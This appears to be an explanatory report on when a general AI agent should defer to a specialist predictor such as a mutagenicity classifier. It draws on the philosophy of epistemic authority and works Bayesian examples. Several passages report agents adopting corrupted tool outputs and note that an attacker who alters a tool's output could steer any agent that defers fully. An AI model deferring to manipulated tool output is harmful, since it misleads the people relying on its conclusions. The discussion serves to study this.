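# When a general AI model should defer to a specialist predictor

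## The question and the ideas it needs

A general AI model defers to a specialist predictor when it lets the predictor's output determine, wholly or partly, what it believes or does. A general model is a language model with very broad training, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scientists now often run these models as agents, which plan their own steps, call software tools and read the results. A specialist predictor, or specialist, is a narrow model or formula that predicts the answer to one kind of question, such as whether a molecule is toxic, what shape a protein folds into, or how many seats an air route will sell next week. Sometimes the specialist's output contradicts the general model's own view, and the general model has to decide what to believe and what to do.

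Drug research offers the clearest example of a general model paired with a specialist predictor. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) describes Agentic-Tx, an agent that Google built on its general model Gemini 2.5 and equipped with 18 tools. One of them, Mutagenicity, predicts from a molecule's structure whether it causes mutations in DNA. The tool is itself a language model, which Google retrained on drug data. Before retraining, the largest version scored 0.508 on this task, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. Afterwards it scored 0.816. So a tool is a specialist because its job is narrow, whatever kind of model it uses.

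Language-model agents also work with specialist predictors in biology and forecasting. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, agents plan and criticise the design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), while ESM, a model of protein sequences, evaluates the mutations and AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the proteins fit together. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise forecasts from TimesFM, a model that extrapolates series of numbers.

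Some toolboxes have far more than 18 tools. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to 1,780 scientific tools, and GPT-5 solved 41.3% of its multi-step tasks with the tools and 32.3% without them. Many of those tools only compute or look things up, and it is easy to decide when to trust something like a molecular-weight calculator. It is harder with a toxicity classifier, which gets a fair share of cases wrong even when it works as intended.

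### Why the two disagree

A general model and a specialist predictor often have different information. Liao and colleagues forecast ticket sales on one Chinese air route from 1 February 2026, two weeks before the Spring Festival holiday. TimesFM, which had only the past sales figures, predicted that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level through the festival, and missed actual sales in that window by 263% on average. The agent looked up sales around the same festival in earlier lunar years, revised the forecast for those dates, and cut the error to 33%. One route and one holiday prove little about forecasting in general, but here the two forecasts differed because the agent knew when the festival fell.

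A general model and a specialist can also give different predictions from identical inputs, because they learned from different data. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model 60 molecules with known properties and asked them to predict the properties of others. GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemistry model on all five physical and quantum-chemical properties, including solubility. But in all 15 repeats, a chemistry model was better at predicting whether a molecule inhibits the protein BACE1. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that the chemistry models were trained mainly on molecular structures, many of them relevant to biochemistry, whereas the general model was also trained on what chemists have written about how molecules behave.

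Sixty examples is very few, and more data narrows the gap or reverses it. Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, compared methods on 26 drug-related properties, including mutagenicity, with about 165,000 labelled records in all. Conventional small models, fitted to each property separately, came first in 47.4% of comparisons, and rules written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first in 1.9%. This was a harsh test of the general models, which wrote their rules in advance and never saw the molecules they were tested on. In weather, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), no language-model agent matches the specialists' numerical forecasts. There is no fixed ranking of general and specialist models, because the better predictor depends on the property and the amount of data.

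The general model also sometimes makes things up. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, found that leading general models identify features of a protein from its raw sequence well above chance, but state their errors as confidently as their correct answers. A general model's confidence therefore doesn't show whether its objection comes from real knowledge or a hallucination.

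### Calling, believing and acting

"Should the model use the tool?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether calling the specialist is worth the price. A prompt in *Federation Is Nearly Free, Reasoning Is Not* (2026) instructs an agent to search for similar known proteins first, and to call AlphaFold, at a listed price of $10 per call, only if the best match shares less than 70% of its sequence or the search finds nothing. Agents often get this sort of decision wrong. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built decision problems whose losses and probabilities they could calculate exactly. In one of them, six of the seven models chose a check that added 0.30 to their loss but would reduce later expected losses by only 0.046.

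Once the specialist's output has arrived, the resources spent on the call no longer matter. The question of belief is then how probable the claim is. The answer does not settle what to do, because the right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a chemist puts the chance that a drug impurity is mutagenic at 0.10. That same probability is probably low enough to keep a compound among early candidates, but far too high to put it in a pill without a laboratory test.

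Chu and Huang found that models can choose the wrong action even when they apparently read the evidence correctly. In one problem, a model chooses a contract for a partner after watching the partner succeed or fail. The cheapest policy keeps the basic contract after a success and switches to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but each time they chose one grade more than they needed. The partners in these problems are not narrow predictors, but an agent can make the same kind of mistake with a classifier, reading its output correctly and then acting on it wrongly.

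Deference concerns how a specialist's output affects what an agent believes and does. An agent could call specialists at all the right moments and still defer badly by copying every output or ignoring them all.

### Credence, track record and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An agent with a credence of 0.30 that a molecule is mutagenic is as confident of that as of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones. The agent's prior is its credence before it sees the specialist's output.

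The specialist's track record is its measured hits and errors on past cases with known answers. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) describes a careful way to get one. Between 2014 and 2017, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences sent the makers of 17 mutagenicity classifiers the structures of 12,140 new chemicals in three batches, and withheld each batch's laboratory results until the predictions were in. The results came from the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria.

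Two numbers summarise such a record. Sensitivity is the share of real mutagens that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-mutagens that it clears. In the last Japanese batch the classifiers averaged a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 80%. People often mistake these figures for the probability that a given verdict is right. The batch held 629 mutagens and 3,780 non-mutagens, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than true hits, and a "mutagenic" verdict was correct only 35% of the time on average. The Ames results used to score the classifiers also contain errors. Honma puts the agreement between laboratories running the same Ames test at around 85%.

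An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the molecules to which it gives a 0.30 probability of being mutagenic are mutagenic. Comparing the average stated probability with the overall rate of events is a poor test of calibration, because the two can match even when the individual probabilities are badly off. In one run reported in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), twelve language models made 257 firm calls on equities. Their stated probabilities averaged 49.1%, close to the true rate of 50.6%, but only 35.6% of the calls were right, and events given higher probabilities tended to happen less often.

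The Brier score is harder to game. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over cases, and lower is better. A credence of 0.30 scores 0.49 if the molecule is mutagenic and 0.09 if it is not, while answering 0.5 always scores 0.25. Because the gap is squared, an agent expects its best score when it states its real credence. If that credence is 0.30, stating it gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while rounding down to a flat "no" (a probability of 0) gives 0.30.

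### One molecule, two verdicts

This report uses one example throughout. An agent on a drug project has to judge whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it would test positive in a sound Ames test. Based on the structure and what it knows about related compounds, the agent assigns a credence of 0.30 that the molecule is mutagenic. It then calls a classifier that had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on its test set. The classifier returns "mutagenic". What should the agent's credence be now, and should the project drop the molecule?

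The numbers are invented and optimistic for the classifier. No tool in the Japanese exercise reached a sensitivity of 0.85 in any batch, though the best did exceed a specificity of 0.90. The agent's 0.30 is about double the share of mutagens among the Japanese chemicals (14.4%), so it already rates this molecule as more likely than average to be a mutagen. Like the tool in Agentic-Tx, the classifier returns only a word, without a probability. The track record is therefore the agent's only evidence of the word's reliability, and the phrase "on its test set" doesn't specify whether that record covers molecules like this one.

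Regulators face a similar problem. ICH M7, the international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines, accepts predictions in place of the Ames test. As *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains, ICH M7 requires two complementary kinds of model, one that applies expert rules and one fitted statistically to past results. If neither raises an alert, the company does not need to test further. If the two conflict, experts may review the case and decide, but Honma points out that the guideline gives them no specific strategy.

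There are three main views on what the agent should do. On the full deference view, it should replace its 0.30 with whatever probability the classifier's record supports. Philosophers of authority call this preemption. On the total evidence view, the word "mutagenic" is one more piece of evidence, which the agent should combine with its 0.30 using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. On the third view, the agent should defer only if the molecule falls inside the classifier's validity domain, the range of inputs on which the classifier has been shown to work.

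These sound like differences of principle, and partly they are. A good deal of the dispute, though, turns on three matters of fact.

Whether to defer depends partly on how much the general model knows that the specialist does not. If the 0.30 comes from a cruder reading of the same structure the classifier analysed, the agent loses little by discarding it. If it comes from a published report on a sister compound, discarding it wastes useful information. The evidence on general models' background knowledge is mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose experiments on seven datasets and found that knowing the chemistry was worth about one extra batch of data on average, with an uncertainty interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches.

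A general model overrules a specialist when it rejects the specialist's output in favour of its own answer. This helps only if the general model can tell which outputs are wrong. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied agents that sorted research papers by subject with the help of a specialist trained on the citations between them. An agent that used the specialist's output was right on 48.1% of papers. Choosing the correct answer whenever one was available would have raised this to 65.6%. The best selection method they could build from ordinary warning signs, such as the specialist's own confidence, reached 53.7%.

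Last, present agents may not weigh evidence at all. Wang and Vemuri's agents, which ran on small Qwen models, gave the specialist's answer between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time at the largest size tested. In *MemToC* (2026), four other small models kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases where a tool gave a wrong one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar problem in stronger models, which answered 85.2% to 93.6% of questions correctly unaided but still adopted corrupted tool outputs on about half of the items they could get right alone. However, Chu and Huang's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal choice at every stage in 96.9% of their problems. The model was told how reliable each partner was and what every action cost, information that a classifier returning one word does not provide.

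## The case for full deference

Full deference is the simplest of the three answers to state, and it is surprisingly hard to beat when the specialist has a good record. The agent with the suspect molecule adopts the probability that the classifier's record supports and gives its own estimate of 0.30 no weight, even as a starting point.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave this view its best-known form. She adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons on which a citizen would otherwise have acted. Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief can likewise replace a person's own reasons for believing something. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she counts anything as an authority on a subject if a conscientious person would let it "stand in for" them in trying to get at the truth about that subject. An authority can be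 a person, an object or even a strategy, so being software does not rule out a mutagenicity classifier.

Her account has four theses, two of which determine what counts as an authority. The justification thesis requires me to judge, conscientiously, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out myself. The dependency thesis requires the authority to form its beliefs in a way that I think is worth copying. This thesis is harder to apply to a machine, since nobody copies the inner workings of a fitted function. But an agent can still ask whether the output depends on things that bear on mutagenicity, such as molecular structure and past Ames results, or on an accident of the training data.

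The remaining two theses describe what follows once something counts as an authority. Content-independence means that an agent's reason to believe the authority doesn't depend on what the authority tells it. If the verdict "mutagenic" gives the agent a reason to believe that the molecule is mutagenic, then "non-mutagenic" would have given it a reason to believe the opposite. Preemption means that the authority's verdict replaces the agent's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. Preemption is the controversial thesis. An agent that gave the classifier 99% of the weight and its own reading 1% would not be treating the verdict as preemptive.

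### The track record argument

The main argument for full deference is Raz's. Suppose I can identify a range of questions on which the authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. I make up my own mind first, then add some weight to the authority's side whenever we disagree. In some disagreements the added weight changes my answer, and there my error rate falls to the authority's. In the rest I keep my own answer and my higher error rate. I can match the authority's error rate across the whole range only if I defer every time.

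Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. An agent and a specialist answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The specialist gets 85 right and the agent 70, and their answers overlap like this:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 60 | 10 |
| Agent wrong | 25 | 5 |

The specialist and the agent disagree on 35 questions, of which the specialist gets 25 right and the agent 10. If the agent sides with itself in a fraction f of those disagreements, its expected score is 85 − 15f, so any f above zero lowers the expected score. Overruling the specialist one time in five gives 82, and overruling it every time gives the agent's own 70. The 15 is the gap between the two accuracies, so the result doesn't depend on how the two sets of mistakes overlap.

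The formula assumes that when the agent and the authority disagree, the agent's decision whether to overrule is unrelated to which of them is right. Jennifer Lackey, a persistent critic of preemption, suggests deferring unless you are certain that the authority is wrong, which drops this assumption. This policy beats full deference if the agent is right in more than half of the cases where it overrules. In the table, the agent is right in only 29% of disagreements, so it would have to be right much more often when it feels certain.

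Defenders of preemption reply that if an agent could reliably spot the specialist's mistakes on some class of questions, it would be the better judge of that class, so the specialist was never an authority there. The logic is fine, but the agent still has to work out on which questions the specialist is an authority, and that is an empirical matter. Wang and Vemuri's best selection method gained a few points over following the specialist throughout, which suggests that the specialist is sometimes an authority on most of the questions but not all.

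The philosopher Arnon Keren proposes suspending judgement whenever the general model and the specialist disagree. In the table, that cuts the mistakes from 15 to 5 but leaves 35 questions unanswered. Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for not answering. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.5 on every disagreement gives a penalty of 0.25 per question. A credence of 0.85 in the specialist's answer gives a penalty of about 0.22, even though the specialist is right in only 71% of disagreements. So on these numbers, suspending judgement is worse than deferring.

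The same table also shows a limit of the track record argument, which proves that the agent should always *side* with the specialist but not how confident it should be. When the two agree, the specialist is right 60 times out of 65, or 92%. When they disagree, it is right 71% of the time. An agent that ignored its own opinion would have to be 85% confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. Raz's argument concerns verdicts, and an agent with credences has more to lose by ignoring its own view.

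Even if an agent's own assessment has some value, the agent may do better to ignore it than to use it badly. The philosopher Worsnip makes this practical case for deference in *Deference to Experts*. A perfectly rational believer might give expert testimony a lot of weight and its own assessment just a little. Real believers know that they tend to overrate themselves, so if the gain from giving their own assessment exactly the right weight is small, always deferring may be the best policy they can actually follow. This seems to me the strongest argument for full deference in AI agents, which often state hallucinations as confidently as facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl used similar reasoning to argue for statistical formulas over clinical judgement.

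Worsnip adds that the rule is most plausible for someone who is incompetent on a question, rather than just less competent than the expert. Below some level of skill, one's own judgement only adds noise. Google's largest TxGemma model barely beat guessing on mutagenicity before its retraining, so its own predictions were not worth combining with a specialist's. The track record argument treats such a model the same as an agent whose unaided answers are nearly as good as the specialist's, though the two cases are very different.

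Narrow predictors also avoid a problem with deferring to people. Worsnip points out that to check whether a human expert is reliable, you need an independent way of knowing whether the expert's claims are true, and if you have that, you hardly need the expert. Most laypeople rely instead on status (degrees, posts, reputation), which is easy to see but sometimes misleading. With a classifier, someone else can do the checking once for everybody, as Japan's health institute did. The agent still has to trust the institute's test, but that requires much less trust than relying on a stranger's expertise.

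### Copying the specialist's probability

We can make "right more often" more exact by using a score. A specialist is an authority for an agent on a claim if the agent expects the specialist to be more accurate on that claim, by a measure such as the Brier score, than the agent would be without the specialist. The definition applies claim by claim, so a classifier can be an authority on one family of molecules but not on another. It depends on the agent's judgement, which can be mistaken. No sensible agent would treat a source as an authority if it expected that source to do worse than assigning a probability of 0.5 to every claim.

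For the deference itself, Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a simple formula. Let P be my probabilities, P′ a set of probabilities that my advisor might turn out to have, and H any claim in the advisor's field. I treat the advisor as an "expert", in Elga's technical sense, if

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

If the weather forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, mine is 60% too, and if hers is 10%, so is mine. My earlier opinion about rain does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so the formula is a fair way to express preemption in terms of credences.

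Elga distinguishes between deferring to a weather forecaster's information and deferring to her judgement, the way she gets from information to opinion. I defer to her information because she has everything I have that bears on the weather, and more. A narrow predictor's judgement may well deserve the same trust, but it rarely has all the relevant information I have, because it takes in a fixed and usually small set of inputs. TimesFM, for example, was given past ticket sales but nothing about the Spring Festival. For an advisor who reasons well but lacks some of my facts, Elga has a different condition, the "guru" condition, under which I adopt the opinion the advisor would have if she knew them.

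The formula requires more than good calibration. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 molecules a 0.80 probability of being mutagenic, and 80 of them are, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. Suppose also that for 40 of the 100, the literature reports a negative test on a close chemical relative, and that only 24 of those 40 are mutagenic, compared with 56 of the other 60. An agent that has read the literature and is looking at one of the 40 should assign a probability of 0.60 rather than copy the classifier's 0.80. Elga's condition holds only if the output is right on average among cases that look *to the agent* the way this one does.

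The agent's prior must also equal the average output it expects from the specialist. An agent at 0.30 that treats a classifier as an expert must expect the classifier's output for this molecule to average 0.30. If the only possible outputs were 0.80 and 0.10, the agent would have to give 0.80 a probability of exactly two in seven. An agent that was sure the output would be 0.80 but kept its own probability at 0.30 would be inconsistent even before it consulted the classifier.

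The classifier in the running example returns only a word, so the agent has to estimate P′ from the classifier's record. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. If 144 of 1,000 molecules are mutagenic, the same share as among the Japanese chemicals, it flags about 122 of the mutagens and about 86 of the other molecules, so a "mutagenic" verdict is right about 59% of the time. On a test set that is half mutagens, which developers sometimes put together for convenience, the verdict is right about 89% of the time. Full deference therefore gives 0.59 or 0.89, and the agent has to use its own judgement to decide which mix of molecules this one comes from. Either figure would justify a laboratory test before the project spends much more on the molecule.

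Elga argues that the condition for full deference almost never holds, because it must cover any opinion the advisor might turn out to have. If I learn that my forecaster is confident of snow tomorrow, I'll expect snow, but if I learn that she is confident it will rain eggplants, I'll conclude that she has gone mad. Similarly, if a toxicity classifier flagged purified water, the sensible conclusion would be that the software is broken. Real deference is always limited to a range of acceptable answers, and an opinion outside that range is a reason to doubt the advisor.

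Elga's second reason would hold even if the advisor were perfect. We should not be certain of our ability to pick good advisors, so we should not be certain of any advisor we pick. One way to fix this is to scale our deference by our confidence that the source is superior, but that gives our own view some weight again.

### Absurd answers and predatory authorities

Elga's eggplants are a problem for the formula, and Lackey uses the same kind of case to object to preemption itself. In the standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient obviously shouldn't, but if the doctor's word has replaced all of the patient's own reasons about medicine, it is hard to see what basis the patient has for objecting or, as Lackey asks, for even finding the advice crazy. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively.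 She argues that, as a general policy, we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace our own with them.

Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, considers authorities who are malicious as well as mistaken. Preemption helps a predator in a position of trust, because a victim who sets aside her own reasons has set aside what she would need to resist. Lackey aims the objection at the newer, modified versions of preemption as well as the original. The people who control software may also be predatory, and an attacker who can alter a tool's output gains the same hold over any agent that preempts. This is a practical worry, since strong models have adopted corrupted tool outputs.

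Zagzebski's own answer is that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. On this reading, preemption requires only that you defer to someone on a question if you take them to be an authority on it. You can comply by deferring or by changing your mind about their authority, depending on whether your belief in their authority or your own view of the question is better supported. A patient who is 99% sure that the doctor is a reliable guide, and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour, should give up the first belief.

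Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, shows why a preemptionist can't easily accept this, though it sounds like common sense. He compares preemption to learning that a widget which looks red is under a red lamp. Its look is then no longer evidence of its colour, and looking again or more carefully won't help, because the lamp has cancelled that whole kind of evidence. If an authority's word does the same to my medical reasons, they have no weight, and I can't use them to reject the authority, as Zagzebski's patient tries to do.

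Grundmann defends preemption by specifying more carefully what it covers. In his example, a pupil named Sara learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. This conflicts with her everyday experience, but Einstein has presumably already considered that experience, along with much else, and is better at weighing it. If Sara adjusts his credence to account for her experience, she will move at least slightly away from what she has every reason to think was the rational response to all the evidence, including hers. The adjustment therefore most likely makes her less rational, and at worst she counts the same evidence twice.

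The argument holds only under three conditions, which Grundmann states explicitly:

- Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence on the subject that Einstein lacks.
- She has no reason to think that his judgement rests on matters outside his field.
- She has no reason to think that the evidence allows several equally rational answers.

Even then, the layperson sets aside only her own reasons within the field. She can still use everything else she knows, and Grundmann identifies three main kinds: social evidence, such as what other experts think; logic and the meanings of words; and knowledge from other disciplines. She can use physics, for example, to reject a forecast of raining potatoes without knowing any meteorology.

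He then applies this to eight outrageous judgements and concludes that six can be rejected. He rejects the 4,000 pills on social evidence, because anyone in contact with the medical world would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. A friend who splits a €242 restaurant bill five ways and says each person owes €450 contradicts himself, since a share can't exceed the whole. One of the eight "experts" is a pocket calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5. Grundmann replies that every textbook disagrees with it, and that a calculator may not be our superior on sums that easy.

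The two failures are the doctor and a pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men, when the listener lives in an isolated community with no access to other opinions. Grundmann accepts that it is rational for the listener to believe them. He qualifies this by noting that someone whose life is at stake might need a second opinion before acting, and that a rational belief can still be false. He also points out that the feeling of absurdity is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. About 85% of people don't switch. Rejecting whatever sounds outrageous would mean rejecting a good deal of physics and mathematics.

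I think Grundmann's reply answers the charge that preemptionists must accept every absurdity, but not the objection about predators. The case Grundmann concedes is the one a predator would try to create, by cutting the victim off from anyone who might disagree. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, argues that an even narrower version of the thesis, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases, doesn't leave people at a predator's mercy. But the protection in Grundmann's version comes almost entirely from having other sources to compare. An agent with a single tool and no second source is in the same position as the isolated village. The international guideline on drug impurities avoids this by calling for two complementary kinds of model.

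One of Grundmann's own examples is also in tension with preemption. He imagines an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all 1,000 independently reach the same answer, he says, their agreement outweighs the expert. He is right, and on a yes-or-no question about 55 laypeople would be enough if each is right 51% of the time and they all independently agree. But their agreement can outweigh the expert only if each opinion carries a little weight. If I am one of the 55, it is hard to see why my own result should count for nothing when I would count the same result from my neighbour.

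For narrow predictors, though, Grundmann's first condition most weakens the case for full deference. He regards it as normally satisfied, which is reasonable for human experts, since a physicist has had the everyday experiences that a pupil has had. But a classifier that takes only molecular structures as input does not receive other evidence, such as the published test on a sister compound or the supplier's note about a contaminated batch. So in the running example, the classifier's verdict can cancel the part of the 0.30 that came from the agent's reading of the structure. It can't cancel the part that came from the agent's knowledge of related compounds, unless the classifier's training data already included that knowledge. Applied strictly, the best available argument for preemption supports replacing only some of the agent's reasons. Full deference needs the further claim that the agent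 has no other reasons.

The debate has since moved on to what to keep if preemption goes. *Making sense of epistemic authority*, for instance, asks which positive duties we might still have towards those who know better once we reject the thesis. <!-- -->

### Letting the specialist decide

Deferring to an expert may not require copying the expert's opinions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that to defer is to prefer that decisions be made with the expert's probabilities and your own goals. They compare it to giving someone power of attorney. You can keep your own opinions, as long as you expect that relying on the attorney's would serve you at least as well in any decision.

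Dorst and colleagues came to this view through a puzzle about experts who doubt themselves. Suppose one of two forecasters is better, you don't know which, and the first is 70% sure that she is. If you adopt the better forecaster's opinions and then learn that the first is better, you must be only 70% sure that she is, which contradicts what you just learned. So Elga-style copying rules out deferring to anyone who doubts their own expertise. A popular fix is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. But they show that under this fix you can count as deferring to a source that you know is wrong. In their example, the source always gives a probability of 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true, so you would lose every bet it placed for you.

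The principle they put in its place is Total Trust. Take any quantity X and any threshold t. Then

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is itself at least t.

If you learn that the forecaster's probability of rain is at least 70%, yours should be at least 70% too. Likewise, if you learn that hers is at most 70%, yours should be at most 70%. This principle doesn't determine what your probability should be if you learn that hers is exactly 70%.

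Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would let the expert make every decision for you. They also prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, except where you are sure the two estimates are the same. A measure is reasonable if, as with the Brier score, you expect to score best by stating your real estimate. Following the expert across thresholds, letting the expert decide, and expecting the expert to be more accurate are therefore equivalent.

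The words "every reasonable measure" matter because tool developers usually report only one or two measures, and a classifier can beat the agent on those and still lead to a worse decision. Here is an example adapted from a case by Dorst and colleagues. An agent gives a molecule a 0.40 chance of being mutagenic and expects the classifier to return either 0.90 or 0.40, with equal probability. In past data, molecules like this one that score 0.90 are mutagenic 80% of the time, and those that score 0.40 never are. The classifier's expected Brier score is 0.165, which is better than the 0.24 for the agent's own estimate. But suppose the project should drop a molecule only if its chance of being mutagenic is above 0.85. If the project follows the classifier, it has a 50% chance of dropping this molecule, and it would do so when the real chance is only 0.80, which is a mistake by its own standard.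 If the agent acted on its own estimate of 0.40, it would keep the molecule and avoid that mistake.

Most deference is local anyway. We trust the forecaster about rain and ignore her views on whether old bananas are safe to eat. Here Total Trust and copying come apart even when the expert has no doubts about herself, and *Local Trust*, a post that explains the paper for a wider audience, shows how with a forecaster called Alice. She gives one of four probabilities of rain. Put in terms of 60 typical days, the record is:

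| Alice's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Share rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so before hearing Alice's forecast you should put the chance of rain at 40%. Her forecast is at least 75% on 24 days, 18 of them rainy, so learning that it is at least 75% moves you to exactly 75%. If you learn that it is at least 25%, you move to 50%. If you learn that it is at most 25%, you move to about 17%, and if you learn that it is at most 75%, you move to about 36%. Each result is on the right side of its threshold, so Total Trust holds and the post's arithmetic is correct. But if you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, you should move to 70%, so you can trust Alice without adopting her exact forecast.

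Suppose that every day someone offers you a ticket for $72 that pays $100 if it rains. If you go by your own 40% forecast, you never buy, and you make nothing over the 60 days. If Alice decides, she buys on the 24 days when her forecast is 75% or 100%, spends $1,728, collects $1,800, and leaves you $72 ahead. If you hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, you do better still, because you buy only on the four days when she is certain and make $112. Letting Alice decide does at least as well as relying on your own forecast at every ticket price from $0 to $100, though at $75 the two come out equal.

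That margin is smaller than the post suggests. If one of the 14 rainy days in the 75% row had been dry, Alice's tickets at $72 would collect only $1,700, a loss of $28. You would then be better off never buying, and Total Trust would fail, although Alice would still look like an excellent forecaster at a glance. The overconfident 75% forecasts pass only because the four perfect ones above them raise the average.

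Copying Alice's forecast is almost as good as correcting it. Your 40% earns an expected Brier score of 0.240, copying her 75% earns 0.1458, and correcting it to 70% earns 0.1450, so copying gets 99% of the available improvement. This is the strongest argument for full deference as a working rule. When a good specialist's probabilities are nearly right, correcting them may gain too little to notice, and an agent that corrects them badly could easily do worse than by copying them.

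The loss from copying a forecaster can be larger. A reply beneath the post describes one who only says 60% or 40%, where it always rains after the 60% and never after the 40%. If you would otherwise forecast 50%, copying her lowers your Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. Treating her 60% as certain rain and her 40% as certain dry weather lowers it to zero, so copying gets only a little over a third of the possible improvement. An agent can't tell this forecaster from Alice by the forecasts alone. It needs to know how often the event happened at each forecast level, and most tools don't provide that record.

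## The case for weighing the specialist's output as evidence

An agent that knows how often an event happened at each forecast level can do better than copy the forecaster. It can work out how strongly each forecast counts for or against the event and combine that with its other evidence. This is the total evidence view, on which an agent should believe whatever all of its evidence supports.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares the expert to a witness at a trial. Jurors don't have to believe an expert witness. They often hear one from each side and weigh the testimony against the rest of the case. Lackey thinks experts are always advisors in this sense. Other critics of preemption are more moderate. Christoph Jäger surveys them in a handbook chapter, *Epistemic Authority*. The moderates, who include Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, allow that replacing your own reasons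 may be sensible when you are clueless and the authority is known to be very reliable, but they deny that such replacement is part of what authority means.

Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński chose a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him that this was nonsense and that 5,500 feet on another route would do, then took off in his own plane without explaining. Bocheński followed him. Jäger points out that the instructor may never have considered the pupil's reasons, which may have been good. Most software likewise takes no account of reasons that fall outside the inputs it was built to take.

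Zagzebski supports preemption with an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, and if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time. She concludes that once we have found an expert, we should always follow the expert, as the rats always choose green. Lackey replies that a person could choose green every time without discarding any reasons, by finding each time that the evidence for green outweighs the evidence for red. The people in the experiment do worse because they match how often they guess green to their 75% confidence in it. An agent with that confidence should guess green every time, without becoming more confident that the next flash will be green.

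Lackey also objects that preemption replaces all of the agent's reasons with the authority's word, so it is unclear how later evidence could count against that word. The agent also has nothing to fall back on if the authority turns out to be a fraud. The second problem is ordinary with software, because developers withdraw faulty versions. If the agent recorded its own estimate of 0.30 before calling the classifier, it can return to that number, but if it overwrote the estimate, it has to start again.

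### One verdict, two molecules

Bayes' rule turns "weigh the evidence" into a calculation, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.30 is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the molecule is mutagenic than if it isn't. The classifier in the running example flags 85% of mutagens and 10% of non-mutagens. A "mutagenic" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.10 = 8.5, and it raises the agent's odds that the molecule is mutagenic from 0.43 to 3.64, a probability of 0.78.

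Suppose the same classifier flags a molecule that the agent had given only a 0.02 probability of being harmful. The likelihood ratio is still 8.5, but the probability rises only to 0.15. The classifier is as good as before, and most of its alarms are false here only because harmless molecules are so common among those the agent rates this low. An agent that defers fully has to treat the two verdicts alike, unless it uses its own judgement to choose a different reference group for each.

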